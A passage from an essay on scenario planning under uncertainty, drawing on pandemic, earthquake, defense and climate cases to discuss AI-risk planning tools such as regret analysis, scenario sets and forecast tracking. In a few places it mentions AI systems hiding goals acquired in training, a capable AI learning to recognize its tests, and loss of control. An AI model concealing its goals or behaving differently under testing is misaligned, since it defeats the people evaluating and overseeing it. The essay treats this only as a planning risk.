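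Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, while officials were still developing the list of capabilities. Critics blamed the poor response partly on the department's preoccupation with terrorism, though one of its planning scenarios described a major hurricane. The capabilities were also less skewed toward terrorism than the scenarios were. A month before the storm, Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, found that about 30 of the 36 capabilities then on the draft list would be useful in both terrorist attacks and other disasters, as emergency medical care and search and rescue are. The bias mattered more for measures to prevent an attack, which do nothing to stop a hurricane, and for how communities used their grants and training time.

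The scenarios also became outdated. Mengesha and colleagues describe a fixed set from the mid-2000s that kept shaping the capability list long after the threats had changed. In 2011 a presidential directive replaced the framework, and the government began asking communities to assess their own risks.

During the 1990s the Pentagon judged how large its forces should be mainly by whether they could fight two wars at nearly the same time, typically against Iraq and North Korea. Its standard scenarios specified details such as how much warning the United States would have. Paul Davis, a defense analyst at RAND, had argued since the early 1990s that planners should vary these details instead of settling on one version of each war. They could change the warning time, the size of the enemy's army and the help from allies, and look for the combinations in which American forces would fail.

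Suppose, for example, that the standard scenario gives two weeks' warning and tanks take ten days to arrive by ship. Buying more tanks makes victory in that scenario more certain. With only five days' warning, though, the extra tanks would arrive too late. Equipment stored near the likely battlefield would help in both cases, but a planner who studied only the standard scenario might never see a reason to pay for it.

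*Capabilities-based planning* means developing capabilities that suit a wide range of circumstances, within a budget that forces planners to choose among them. The budget is essential to the definition because somebody can imagine a use for almost any weapon. The Pentagon adopted the approach in its 2001 defense review, which paid more attention to how an enemy might fight than to who the enemy would be or where the war would occur. Davis set out the method in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002). Without a named enemy, it is also hard to decide how much is enough. By 2018, American defense strategy again gave priority to particular rivals, China and Russia.

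Davis's method still needs scenarios, but uses many of them as tests. The homeland security planners followed the method's general form, and Mengesha and colleagues have since applied it to AI. But a list of capabilities is only as broad as the scenarios used to write it, and in 2007 most of the planners' scenarios described one kind of enemy.

### Climate: the worst case that became the default

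Climate models need estimates of how much greenhouse gas people will emit. In 2011 researchers published four pathways for climate modelers to share. The highest, RCP8.5, was named for the extra heating it would cause by 2100, 8.5 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface. It described a world of about 12 billion people with slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no policies to limit warming. Its emissions were high even compared with other scenarios that had no climate policy.

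Climate scientists had a good reason to use such a pathway. Strong warming is easier to tell apart from natural variations in the weather, so a model run on RCP8.5 gives clearer results. But many studies and news reports called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which suggested that the world would follow it unless governments acted.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, a 2020 comment in *Nature*. They pointed out that RCP8.5 required coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, which would exceed some estimates of recoverable coal. They thought policies already in place would lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. They asked researchers to label the pathway as an unlikely worst case and to study likelier ones alongside it.

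The label matters when someone asks what a policy would achieve. Suppose that damage rises with the square of warming, and that a policy would hold warming to 2°C. Measured against a future with 5°C, it avoids

5² − 2² = 21 units of damage

and measured against one with 3°C, it avoids

3² − 2² = 5 units

The choice of comparison makes the same policy look more than four times as valuable. But an engineer designing a sea wall may be right to plan for the worst case, even if it is unlikely, because people can die if the wall is too low.

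Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway later in 2020, in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO₂ emissions*. They found that its total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the real total, and that it best matched the emissions expected by mid-century under existing and announced policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on emissions from land-use change, which are very uncertain, and that fossil fuel emissions were heading well below the pathway. A close match over 15 years is weak evidence about 2100, because the pathways start close together and diverge mainly later.

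A stronger defense is that warming could release more carbon than expected from soils and thawing ground, leaving more greenhouse gas in the air than people's own emissions would suggest. Hausfather and Peters accepted this possibility. It is a reason to keep studying very high levels of warming, but it doesn't make a fivefold growth in coal use any more likely.

Researchers had argued twenty years earlier about whether such scenarios should carry probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 emissions scenarios and declined to call any of them more likely than the others. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, criticized this in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001). He argued that officials have to know how likely dangerous warming is before they can decide how much to spend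 on avoiding it. He warned that if the experts gave no probabilities, people who knew less would supply their own.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, answered in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that researchers in the natural sciences can often estimate a probability from repeated measurements, but that nobody can repeat the twenty-first century to see how often people choose coal. People also respond to forecasts, so governments might act on a probability for high emissions and thereby make it wrong. Grübler and Nakicenovic wanted researchers to study the whole range of outcomes without guessing which was most likely.

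In the same year, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% chance that the world would warm by between 1.7°C and 4.9°C from 1990 to 2100. The history of RCP8.5 also supports Schneider's view, because many readers assumed that a pathway without a stated probability was the expected one. But Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that emissions depend on what people decide. A sensible compromise is to give probabilities that assume a particular policy, as Hausfather and Peters did when they estimated warming under existing policies. Researchers can then revise the estimate when the policies change.

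In 2021, the IPCC said that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 and its successor had become unlikely because of changes in the energy industry. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (2026), which sets out the newest generation of scenarios, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues judge the old top level of emissions implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. Their own high scenario is lower. This less extreme replacement came 15 years after RCP8.5 was published, and thousands of studies used RCP8.5 in the meantime.

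### Why some plans held up better

| Case | How well people understood the causes | How far the measures would transfer | Whether anyone revised the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu in the UK | Well for flu, poorly for a new disease | Equipment and the draft law well, the strategy badly | Barely, until after COVID-19 |
| ShakeOut | Well, from shaking to damage | Well, to earthquakes on other faults | Loss estimates within three years |
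| US planning scenarios | Poorly for new kinds of attack | Response well, prevention of attacks badly | Not for years |
| RCP8.5 | Well for the climate, poorly for coal use | Sea walls well, estimates of what a policy achieves badly | Yes, but slowly |

Good physics helped most when it covered the whole chain of events. Engineers could follow the ShakeOut earthquake from the fault to a cracked water main. Climate scientists understood just as well how carbon dioxide warms the air, but RCP8.5 also required a guess about a century of energy prices and politics, and the error was in that guess. A plan can be weak even when solid science supports most of its scenario, if what people should do depends on the uncertain part.

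General measures made up for many mistakes in the scenarios. Masks, emergency powers, rescue teams and stronger buildings were useful beyond the events that prompted them. The British flu plan failed where it relied on the specific assumption that nobody could stop the disease. That mistake was also the hardest to correct after the virus arrived, because a country can't build a national testing system in a week.

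Revision mattered more for the flu strategy than for ShakeOut, since a city can strengthen its buildings without knowing exactly which earthquake is coming. Officials left the flu strategy unchanged for eight years while SARS-like diseases kept appearing. In late 2018 they recognized that it needed a "refresh", but Hallett found that they meant only minor changes. Reviewing a plan on schedule won't help if nobody questions its main assumption.

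These cases are only a rough guide to AI. Four examples, picked with hindsight, can't show how often planning from one scenario works, and the earthquake in the ShakeOut scenario hasn't happened yet, so its measures are still untested. The planners also had much more evidence than AI planners do. Geologists can dig up traces of ancient earthquakes, and doctors have records of several flu pandemics, but nobody has seen a transition to transformative AI.

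AI risk is more like terrorism than earthquakes in that the source of the risk can adapt to precautions. Terrorists look for unguarded targets, rival AI companies can look for gaps in an agreement, and a capable AI system might learn to recognize its tests, whereas a fault behaves the same way after a city strengthens its buildings. AI also resembles climate change, because people are choosing the path as they go and a scenario can influence their choices.

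AI may differ from these fields most in its speed. Strain on the San Andreas fault builds up over centuries, and climate researchers could spend 15 years correcting a pathway and still have most of the century ahead. AI companies release stronger models every few months. Even reviewing a plan every three years, as Hallett recommends for Britain's emergency strategy, would be far too slow if the plan assumes AI will automate most research within three years.

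## Checking the plan against other paths

British officials had no plan to contain a pandemic because neither of their two disease scenarios required one. A planner who has designed measures for one AI path can find such gaps earlier by checking whether those measures would also work on other paths. These other paths have to differ enough from the original to make the plan fail, and there have to be few enough of them to study.

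### Building a set of alternatives

Scenario builders usually list the things they are unsure about, such as how fast AI improves or how many companies lead, and give each a few possible values. Ten variables with five values each give

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

combinations. A planner who spent one minute on each would need more than 18 years without a break. According to Convergence Analysis, people can usually reason through every combination only up to about four to six variables.

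Planners shorten the list of scenarios by looking for pairs of values that can't occur together, a method called *morphological analysis*. Ten variables with five values each make 45 pairs of variables, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so planners have only 1,125 combinations to judge. Ruling out one combination removes a twenty-fifth of the full list, or 390,625 scenarios.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) describes how the British government used this method in 2023 for its first scenarios of AI in 2030. Officials chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They tested each outcome against every other and discarded implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The eight they left out had also passed the coherence test, and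 any of them might have exposed a weakness in a particular policy.

The June 2026 update has six uncertainties because officials separated job losses from how widely people use AI. Each uncertainty has a scale from 1 to 5, and the update again includes five scenarios.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Organizations limit its use, and security measures contain most harms |
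| Open Frontier | The same | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best, and criminals misuse them widely |
| Augmented Growth | Match most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, and allies share safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Many office workers lose their jobs, and most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The US and China race, and AI systems hide goals that they picked up in training |

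The Government Office for Science declines to estimate how likely each scenario is. It also leaves any British government response out of the scenarios, so that departments can test their own policies against each one. It expects the actual future to mix elements of several scenarios or to move from one to another.

Even the lowest capability score describes systems substantially better than those of mid-2026, so none of the scenarios covers a halt in progress. The scenarios also generally assume that people will use AI more as it becomes more capable, though the office accepts that laws, costs or distrust could prevent this. A department whose plan depends on businesses adopting AI quickly should therefore add a scenario in which AI becomes very capable but few organizations use it.

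The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built its set in a similar way. It began with 25 factors and kept nine, each either true or false, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. These make 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG's staff then looked for pairs and triplets of values to rule out. They judged that the United States and China would not start huge state-backed projects to beat each other unless AI could automate AI research. That judgment removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128. If the two governments would race sooner, perhaps for military reasons, the test is missing all 128.

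CFG also left out futures in which powerful *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, exist without large-scale misuse. It considered these futures plausible but thought the dangerous versions mattered more to policymakers. That is a sensible choice for a warning, but it makes restrictions on open models look better than they would in a balanced test.

*The future of AI* describes five core scenarios, each with two possible endings, which CFG settled on after reviews by outside experts. In Plateau, progress slows. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete for control. In Diplomacy, a serious incident leads governments to agree on limits. In Takeoff, AI automates its own improvement. CFG gave no probabilities for these scenarios. Plateau has progress leveling off by late 2026, which hasn't happened, but a planner can keep the scenario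 and move the slowdown to a later year.

Kilian and colleagues instead narrowed their 15 million combinations by asking experts to forecast each feature, then using a computer to find four scenarios that captured clusters in the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that the four scenarios are only as reliable as the forecasts behind them. This is a serious drawback, because planners want alternatives mainly in case the experts are wrong.

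Using a ready-made set of alternative paths saves work, but someone testing a particular plan should begin with its critical assumptions. The pact between the two rival AI companies depends on nobody else being close behind and on inspectors being able to see what each company is training. Useful alternatives therefore include a future in which a third company catches up and one in which a rival trains models in secret. A future that differs only in how many people lose their jobs would not test either assumption.

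### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

*Robust decision making* reverses the usual order by starting with a plan and then searching for futures in which it fails. Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed the method. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with using models and data to describe a single best-estimate future.

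The idea goes back to a dispute at RAND about computer simulations of war. In 1982, as British ships sailed to the Falkland Islands, skeptics challenged the modelers to predict how the war would go. The modelers declined, saying their simulations offered insight, not predictions. Lempert and colleagues later thought the skeptics had asked the wrong question. Even if a simulation can't predict a battle, it may help a commander choose which forces to bring.

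The method has a repeating cycle.

1. The planner writes down the plan, its goals and everything uncertain that could affect it.
2. A computer model runs the plan hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions.
3. The planner looks for what the failures have in common. They might all involve a late start, for example.
4. The planner amends the plan, often by adding an action to take only if a chosen signpost appears.
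5. The computer runs the new plan, and the planner looks for new failures.

Lempert and a colleague used an early version to study whether governments should reduce greenhouse gases with a carbon tax alone or also subsidize clean technology. They generated 1,611 futures from a model with 30 uncertain inputs. Every future matched the historical record from 1950 to 2000, but emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten. The tax alone did best when climate damage was small and new technology faced few barriers to spreading. Otherwise, the tax and subsidies did better together. The combination was also the safer choice, because it did only slightly worse in the futures that favored the tax alone, while the tax alone did much worse in the others. A computer search for futures that would contradict this conclusion found none.

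People planning for AI risk have no model this good. Economists have long records of how people adopt new technology, but nobody has records of a company where AI systems do most of the research. Planners could run Google DeepMind's equation for the growth of AI software thousands of times with different values, but it covers only the speed of progress, not whether a rival would keep its promises.

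People therefore have to do much of the search. In the invented company, a planner could ask colleagues to describe futures in which internal monitoring fails. They might notice that monitoring fails whenever thieves copy a model and run it elsewhere, however fast AI is progressing. The planner adds better security against theft and asks again. A colleague points out that the new security slows everyone down, so managers will exempt their most urgent projects, which are also likely to involve the most powerful models. The plan now needs a rule about exemptions. The planner can stop when the remaining failures are too unlikely to matter or would cost too much to prevent.

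Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that pursuing better predictions can be counterproductive on problems like climate change. One reason is political. If a policy rests on a forecast, its opponents can attack the forecast instead of debating the policy's merits.

### Choosing a plan by regret

Once planners know how several plans would do on each path, they still have to choose a plan. The value formula introduced earlier requires a probability for each path, which people may not agree on. Planners can instead compare plans by *regret*, which doesn't require these probabilities. A plan's regret on a path is the best result any available plan could achieve on that path, minus its own result.

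Suppose there are two possible paths, one fast and one slow. Plan X is tailored to the fast path, plan Y to the slow path, and plan Z consists of general measures.

| Plan | Payoff on the fast path | Payoff on the slow path | Regret on the fast path | Regret on the slow path | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Y | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Z | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

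Z has the smallest worst-case regret. It isn't the best plan on either path, but it scores at most 3 points below the best plan on each.

Probabilities can then show how far this choice depends on the odds. If *p* is the probability of the fast path, the expected values are

X: 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*

Y: 0*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 − 8*p*

Z: 7*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + *p*

Z beats Y when *p* is above 2/9 (about 0.22) and beats X when *p* is below 4/7 (about 0.57). Two colleagues who put the chance of the fast path at 25% and 55% should therefore both choose Z, despite their large disagreement. They would need to resolve it only if one of them gave a figure outside that range.

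However, a plan's regret depends on which other plans are on the list, including plans that nobody would choose. Suppose someone proposes a reckless plan, V, that scores 15 on the fast path and −5 on the slow path. The best result on the fast path is now 15, so Z's regret there rises from 3 to 8. X's regret rises to 5 on the fast path and stays at 6 on the slow one. V's worst regret is 13, which rules it out, but adding it to the list makes X look better than Z, because X's worst regret is now 6 and Z's is 8. Planners should therefore compare only plans that someone could carry out and would seriously consider.

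Lempert and colleagues often count the futures in which a plan's regret stays below some limit, so that one extreme future doesn't determine which plan is chosen. This works well for a water company's plans or a tax policy, but for AI it could hide the most important result, because a plan might stay below the limit in 95% of futures and end in catastrophe in the rest.

### Twenty measures for Europe

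CFG used its five scenarios to choose measures for European governments and the EU. In CFG's *AI Preparedness*, evaluators rated more than forty options for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and how well each would work across the scenarios. They also gave their overall confidence in each option and voted for their top ten. CFG kept twenty options that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and votes. If three or more evaluators saw a serious downside in a particular scenario, CFG flagged the option as potentially controversial.

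CFG rated six of the twenty as very urgent. They include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, defending critical infrastructure with AI, and funding basic research on AI safety. Another is a single European capital market, so that AI companies can raise money across the continent. CFG considers this critical in Big AI and Arms Race, where competing depends on raising large sums. It matters less if progress levels off, but businesses would still need money to put AI to use.

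Half of the twenty options aren't specific to AI, as one would expect when evaluators reward usefulness in every scenario. CFG states that it favors robust, tractable measures over highly scenario-specific ones. Suppose one measure scores 10 in Takeoff and 0 in the other four scenarios, while another scores 3 in all five. The second ranks higher, with 15 points to 10, even if Takeoff is the only scenario in which millions of lives are at stake.

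The ratings are also opinions about scenarios that CFG wrote and options drawn largely from its own research. Someone with other fears might rate the same options very differently. For example, CFG wants special zones where companies can build data centers quickly, because Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing power. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast might see the extra computing power as a drawback in Takeoff.

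CFG also warns governments not to pick and choose, since many of the options depend on one another. This makes the package more fragile than its parts. If each of the twenty had an independent 90% chance of becoming policy, the chance that all of them did would be

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

CFG itself rates the capital market's political tractability as low. A package can suit every AI future and still fail because European governments don't agree to one part of it.

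### Rating what a government can do

Mengesha and colleagues tested capabilities instead of policies. A capability is something a government can do to a particular target, such as containing an AI system already in use. The team listed 65 capabilities and planned to rate them against nearly 30 scenarios.

The scenarios cover four threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. For each threat, the team chose three features with two possible values each, such as whether anyone intends the outcome, and looked for scenarios to fit all eight combinations. The raters then asked five questions about a capability in each scenario: whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether the response would fail without it, how effective it would be, and how much harm it would do to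 other people.

The answers can support different rules for deciding what to prepare.

| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No regret | It helps without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | It helps and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps and has no substitute |
| Worst case | It helps and has no substitute in one of the most severe scenarios |

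Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. If this holds up, governments could start on both before agreeing on how much risk to accept. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive capabilities. Mobilizing institutions counted as decisive in just 4% of scenarios, while containing systems already in use did so in 32%, the highest share.

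The team also looked at how much a government could leave until a crisis began. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can handle more of the response.

These figures are only an illustration, because the team's own members rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, none more than twice. A full table would rate all 65 across 28 scenarios, for a total of 1,820 entries. Mengesha and colleagues say they don't hold the results strongly. A larger group of experts might produce a different order.

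The choice of scenarios also matters, as it did for the American planning scenarios that were mostly about terrorism. Whenever several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, the team chose the most severe one, so a capability that does well in most scenarios has done well mainly in severe crises. In a rough check against the British government's five futures, every scenario could happen in at least two of those futures, but few could happen in Slow Burn, and most fitted Take-Off better.

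The name "no regret" also overstates what the rule guarantees. A capability can pass even if it does significant harm to third parties, as long as the harm isn't severe. The rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps but subtracts nothing for those in which using it would be a disaster. It also ignores cost. Mengesha and colleagues accept that their method ranks capabilities by priority but doesn't set a budget.

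### The case for starting with resilience

Some critics think planners shouldn't start from a dramatic path. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, make the most developed case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in 2025. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did in factories, and people to stay in control. They still recommend *resilience*, which means acting now to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can foresee, and they don't ask governments to rely on their forecast.

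They reject probabilities as a guide. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Neither approach works for an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events and no precise model.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a compromise between planning for superintelligence and planning for AI as a normal technology doesn't work well, because protection against one danger can increase another. Allowing only a few companies to build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence. If AI is a normal technology, the same restriction concentrates power and leaves everyone depending on a few models with the same flaws. They add that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

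Many measures avoid this conflict. Governments can protect the free press, hire technical experts, require companies to report accidents, protect whistleblowers and build early warning systems. Defenses against biological attack, such as controls on dangerous materials, work whether or not the attackers use AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns against "the false comfort of prediction" and says that resilience matters for gradual harms as well as catastrophes.

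Governments have been slow to take this advice. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up essay for the Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that resilience requires ordinary policymaking to work better. The US federal government is sluggish, and officials find it easier to justify acting against AI companies than changing society at large. This delay also weakens the case for relying on resilience, since measures can't protect anyone until governments adopt them.

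One group of their proposals is a bet on a particular path. They want governments to promote competition and the release of open models, though they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so changing course would come too late for models already released.

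In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues set out a similar approach for the United States. They wrote it in the summer of 2026 for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They were unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so they wanted measures that would have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appeared. The measures also had to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid delaying the use of existing AI, penalizing cautious companies or creating a regulator that others could misuse.

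One recommendation is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests AI models. Another is a consortium to develop ways for rival countries to check how each other's AI chips are used. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on this technology. Other recommendations are harder to call low-regret. For example, Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power, but people who worry most about a hasty race would expect this to make China rush.

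These measures are meant to be worthwhile on many paths, but Fist and colleagues found them by studying one, on which AI automates AI research. Someone planning for general resilience would have had little reason to propose technology for inspecting foreign data centers. Low-regret tests work well for removing bad measures from a list, but a planner still needs specific dangers in mind to think of the measures.

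### When general measures are too weak

The main drawback of choosing measures that suit every path is that they may not be enough on the worst one. Krueger (2026) argues in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will probably begin to improve itself within two to ten years. The group expects the resulting systems to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

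Barnett and Scher (2025) make the argument in more detail for MIRI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rate the current light-touch approach as high-risk for both loss of control and misuse. They doubt that better defenses would be enough, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

Barnett and Scher propose an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They hope governments will eventually use it, but they argue that even people who doubt the danger should want the option, since its monitoring would also help against terrorism and international instability. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably object that a system able to stop AI everywhere gives great power to whoever controls it, even if they never use it. Barnett and Scher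 partly acknowledge this danger, rating a halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium-risk for locking in a harmful regime.

In the earlier example, the choice of plan depends on this dispute. Plan Z did well because its general measures gave it a score of 7 on the fast path. If they gave it only 3, Z's worst regret would be 7, higher than X's 6, and Z would not have the highest expected value at any probability of the fast path. At a 38% chance of the fast path, Z would score about 4.9 and the other two about 5.0 each. The case for general measures therefore depends on an estimate of how well they would work in the worst future, for which planners have the least evidence.

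Planners who can't settle this could divide the budget. If payoffs rise in proportion to spending, putting half into X and half into the weaker Z would give

fast path: (10 + 3) ÷ 2 = 6.5

slow path: (2 + 6) ÷ 2 = 4

The worst regret would be 4, compared with 6 for X alone and 7 for Z alone.

But some measures do little until they are complete. An agreement to halt AI won't hold if inspectors can check only half the data centers. Responses to some of the loss-of-control scenarios in the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues also need to be complete to be of much use. It may therefore be better to finish a few measures against the worst path than to start many. The pilot suggests that a few could be enough. Compared with its less severe global catastrophes, its existential scenarios required only one additional capability, which was containing computing power, models, systems in use and infrastructure.

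## Tracking the path and deciding when to change the plan

People who adopt a plan will soon have better evidence about the path than its authors had, because they will have seen part of it happen. If the reference path has dates, planners can compare them with events. Suppose the invented company expected AI to write most of its research code by June, but this doesn't happen until September. The later dates in the plan probably need to move as well. If the path had no dates, the company would learn much less, because it couldn't tell that the change had come late.

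The AI Futures Project wrote a detailed path in *AI 2027*, waited, and then checked whether events were roughly following it. If events are on the path, the team estimates how fast reality is moving compared with the story and shifts the remaining dates to match. If events are heading somewhere else, shifting the dates won't help, and planners need a different path.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) scores the pace of each numerical prediction. A score of 1 means events are moving as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. In the story, for example, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story came out in April and $500 billion in October. Going by these dates alone, the increase took six months instead of two, about a third of the story's pace.

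Overall, progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, but the measures differed widely. OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $20 billion a year, slightly above the story's $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the story predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey in which other forecasters made similar mistakes. According to the AI Futures Project, they expected a score of 88% on the same test by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81%, and they underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two.

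The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that the low score came mostly from a correction to the starting point. The team had decided that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than it had thought when it wrote the story.

The overall figure also depends on how the team averaged the scores. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. The team preferred to average within each category first, which gave 58–66%, because it thinks computing power is a weaker indicator of AI capability than other measures.

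This choice affects the dates. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which begins about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after it. At 65% of the pace, these become

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or late 2027

33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

At 84%, the takeoff would begin after only 25 months, in the spring of 2027. The team also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. After allowing for this, it put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

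Adjusting a story's pace by a single multiplier can't correct its other errors. The story gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, but in early 2026 the team estimated the real lead at zero to two months. For some measures, this difference matters more than a year's delay would, because a company with no lead can't run a long safety test without falling behind, whatever the year.

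### Checks by other people

The AI Futures Project was grading its own work, so outside checks are useful. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written six months after the story was published, found that an AI system had beaten the score the story had predicted for August 2025 on a test of computer use, but only in October. The result came from a different version of the benchmark, which the author considered interchangeable with the original.

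FutureSearch, which had contributed the most cautious of the original forecasts, moved its median date for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031 in its *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026), partly because real events had resembled the story in *AI 2027*. In the story, a model becomes a skilled hacker as a side effect of learning to code. Anthropic had just reported the same of Claude Mythos Preview, which found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted the model to about 40 organizations. In the story, a company keeps a similar model to itself in January 2027.

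Some of the other parallels are looser. In the story, companies dismiss individual employees who sympathize with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this to the Pentagon designating all of Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on military use, a decision that a judge blocked. People who look for matches in a long story will find some, and FutureSearch acknowledges that it couldn't measure how many details were right. Still, dangerous hacking ability arrived at least as early as in the story, while progress on several benchmarks was slower. A security team that had postponed its work because of the 65% figure would have been unprepared.

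### How the forecast changed during 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts repeatedly over the year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerned the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. By August, the group thought events were moving at 70–90% of the story's pace. The latest revision, from November, appears in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* and concerns a *superhuman AI researcher*, which could take over AI research from people.

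| 2026 | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February | 2025 predictions at about 65% of the pace | Takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030 |
| April | Faster growth in the length of tasks AI can do | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August | Pace of 70–90% | Automated coder in mid-2027 if the pace stays at 75% |
| November | METR's study of Anthropic | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

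The November change was the largest. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had been about 2030. The team also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. It calculated that if METR was right, AI's speedup of research, the measure that had scored worst in February, was five months ahead of the story.

That result depends heavily on one study of one company. thezvi reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new data came in.

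In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* drew almost the opposite conclusion from data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Real research work is messier than a benchmark, and AI completes much shorter tasks in that work than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests would suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October than those projections implied. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which had published less detail.

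Both findings could be true. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and AI can speed up research by doing thousands of short tasks even if it can't complete a long one. A planner worried about AI improving itself should give more weight to the speed of research, and one worried about office jobs should give more weight to performance on messy work.

The revisions don't require a company to rewrite its plan every quarter. The forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, so a company that followed each change would have stopped projects and then restarted them. thezvi suggests a better test, under which a plan is bad if it needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would allow, or if it depends on that date and has no fallback for a later one. Work that avoids both problems can continue while the forecasts change.

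### Signposts and if-then commitments

A signpost requires something to happen in the world, whereas a forecast can change just because its author has changed their mind. Redwood Research wished that Anthropic had published intermediate predictions with its forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, so that people could check them before then. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades another well-known AI forecast, goes further and lists what would change its grades.

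A useful signpost for the invented company would be the share of changes to training code that go through without human correction. If that share rises quickly, monitoring becomes urgent. A second signpost would be the time between the company's best model and its rival's. If a third company catches up with them, the two-company pact needs a new signatory, however fast AI is improving.

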